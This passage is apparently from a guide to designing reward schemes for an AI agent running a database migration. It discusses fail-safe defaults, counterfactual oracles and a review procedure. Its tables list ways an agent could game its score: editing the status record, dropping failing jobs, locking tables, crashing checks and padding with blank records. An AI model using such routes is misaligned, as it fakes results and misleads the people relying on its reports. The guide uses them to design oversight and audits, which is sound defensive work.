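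The company can avoid this by making sure a cancellation never leaves anyone better off than the worst result they could have got honestly. It would withhold payment only from whoever interfered and use other evidence to settle everyone else's payments. To know who interfered, it needs a log that the agent can't edit.

A check that crashes raises the same problem, because the company has to decide how to treat a missing result. Massacci's *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* traces the usual advice to design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975. Security designers have taken their principle of *fail-safe defaults* to mean that a system should deny access unless it has a reason to grant it. One advantage is that people notice when access is wrongly denied, because staff complain if they can't open a door, while a door that opens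 for everyone may stay that way for months.

Applied to the migration, the principle means that a crashed check counts as "unfinished". Suppose crashing the script takes 3 points off the agent's score. If a crash counted as success, an agent that had predicted success would score 147 by causing one. If a crash counts as failure, an agent that predicted failure scores 97 by causing one. Honest repairs score 110, so crashing the script scores higher than doing the work only if a crash counts as success.

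That depends on the bonus, however. Without it, repairs would earn only 60 and the crash would still earn 97, so the safe default would give the agent another easy way to cause failure. Accidental crashes also hurt honest agents, as false alarms in an audit do, and the combined rate of accidental crashes and false alarms has to stay below 8%.

Massacci argues that denying access may no longer be an adequate default for cars, planes and other connected machines. A pilot who needs to override a faulty autopilot is in danger if the system refuses. The right default therefore depends on whether wrongly denying access or wrongly allowing it does more harm. Often the company can avoid choosing a default by saving the evidence and rerunning the check, so that a crash in the check delays the result but doesn't decide it. Someone who gains from the delay would still have a reason to cause one.

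### Scoring only what the agent couldn't affect

The company could also pay only for results that the agent had no way to influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed this for an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. With some small probability, a mechanism hides the oracle's answer from everyone, which they call an *erasure*. An automatic system then waits for the real outcome and scores the answer. If there is no erasure, people read the answer but the oracle earns nothing for it. The reward is

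I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle does best by reporting what F would be, on average, if nobody read the answer. It gains nothing from a self-fulfilling forecast, because whenever its answer counts, nobody has seen it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by drawing the causes of the reward as a diagram, in which the actual state of the world no longer affects what the oracle earns.

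Such an oracle learns slowly. If erasures happen 1% of the time, 10,000 questions produce only 100 scored answers. After an erasure, people also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which they had read the second one's answer. The outcome still has to happen before a forecast can be scored, so for a forecast about a medical treatment, doctors have to test the treatment without having seen the forecast.

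Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones. It learned to predict 6 for a company that would have earned 6, but publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8, whereas a published forecast of 10.5 would have been correct.

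*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that such answers describe the wrong world, because anyone who asks a question intends to read the answer. It argues instead for forecasts that remain accurate after people have read them. But several forecasts may meet that condition, as in the bank-run example, and somebody has to choose one.

How much this objection matters depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings that help them avoid the predicted harm. A forecast of what would happen if nobody read the warning suits them well. The same paper describes an oracle that plans as if nobody will read its answer, although people read every one. This wastes no answers, but because none are actually erased, there are no real cases to check the oracle's predictions against.

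Hiding a forecast wouldn't stop the migration agent from locking a table, so the company would have to withhold access as well. It could ask the agent for forecasts on 20 projects before giving it access to any of them, then pick two at random, keep the agent out of those two, and base its reward only on those two forecasts. The agent would have a reason to forecast all 20 honestly and no reason to sabotage the other 18. However, the company would lose the agent's help on two projects, and the forecasts would only describe how each project would go without the agent.

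### A review before the objective goes live

Somebody at the company can test an objective on paper before using it:

1. Write down the target exactly as the check will read it, and then write down its opposite.
2. List the three cheapest ways to cause each of them.
3. Work out what the agent would earn in each case, counting all of its payments.
4. Change the design and repeat until honest work earns the most.

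For the migration, neither the target nor its opposite mentions the database. The target is "at five o'clock on Friday, the status record reads 'finished'". The opposite is that the record does not read 'finished' at that time, which also covers an empty record and a crashed script.

Suppose the copying program writes "finished" after completing every job on a list, and the agent can edit that list. The six easiest routes with a bonus of 50 are listed below.

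| Result | How the agent causes it | Cost | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | Edits the status record | 5 | 145 |
| Finished | Removes the crashing jobs from the list | 8 | 142 |
| Finished | Repairs the jobs | 40 | 110 |
| Not finished | Locks a table | 2 | 98 |
| Not finished | Crashes the script | 3 | 97 |
| Not finished | Writes "unfinished" in the record | 5 | 95 |

Two kinds of faking beat honest work, so the design fails. The company moves the decision to a machine that the agent can't change. At five o'clock on Friday, that machine saves copies of both databases and checks whether they contain the same number of customer records. The agent can no longer gain by editing the status record or the job list. If the comparison crashes, an engineer runs it again on the saved copies, so a crash no longer determines the result.

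The new target is that both copies contain the same number of records. The agent can easily fake this by filling the gaps in the new database with blank records, which takes perhaps 12 points off its score and leaves it with 138. The company therefore has someone compare 200 randomly chosen records with the originals. If 2% of the records are blank, the chance that all 200 look fine is 0.98^200, or just under 2%. An agent that adds blanks only when the engineers have missed the deadline now earns 102, which is less than the 105 it gets for doing nothing.

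On the failure side, the lock still earns 98, too close to the 110 for repairs. If repairs cost 53 instead of 40, the lock would earn more. The company therefore keeps a log of locks on the separate machine, and pays the agent nothing if the log shows that the agent held up the work. No outcome in this scheme pays less than zero, so the agent can't use a cancellation to escape a loss. The table gives the best version of each plan under the final design, assuming engineers trace half of the locks.

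| Plan | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| Call success and repair the jobs | 110 |
| Call success and do nothing | 105 |
| Call success and add blank records if the engineers are late | 102 |
| Call failure and do nothing | 65 |
| Call failure and lock a table if the engineers are about to finish | 64 |
| Call failure and crash the comparison | 62 |

Honest work now earns the most, though only 5 points more than doing nothing. If repairs use up more than 45 points, the agent will leave the migration alone, which does no damage but doesn't help either.

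The third step of the review is to count all the points the agent receives, because of cases like the support requests in the earlier example. If a failed migration also brought the agent those 150 points, the lock would earn it about 161, even if the agent lost those points as well when caught. The company would have to stop giving points for those requests or trace far more of the locks.

The review also covers only the routes somebody has thought of. Before the real migration, the company can let the agent work on a copy and watch what it does. If the agent finds an easier route, the company adds it to the list and repeats the calculation. It should also repeat the calculation whenever the agent gets new permissions.
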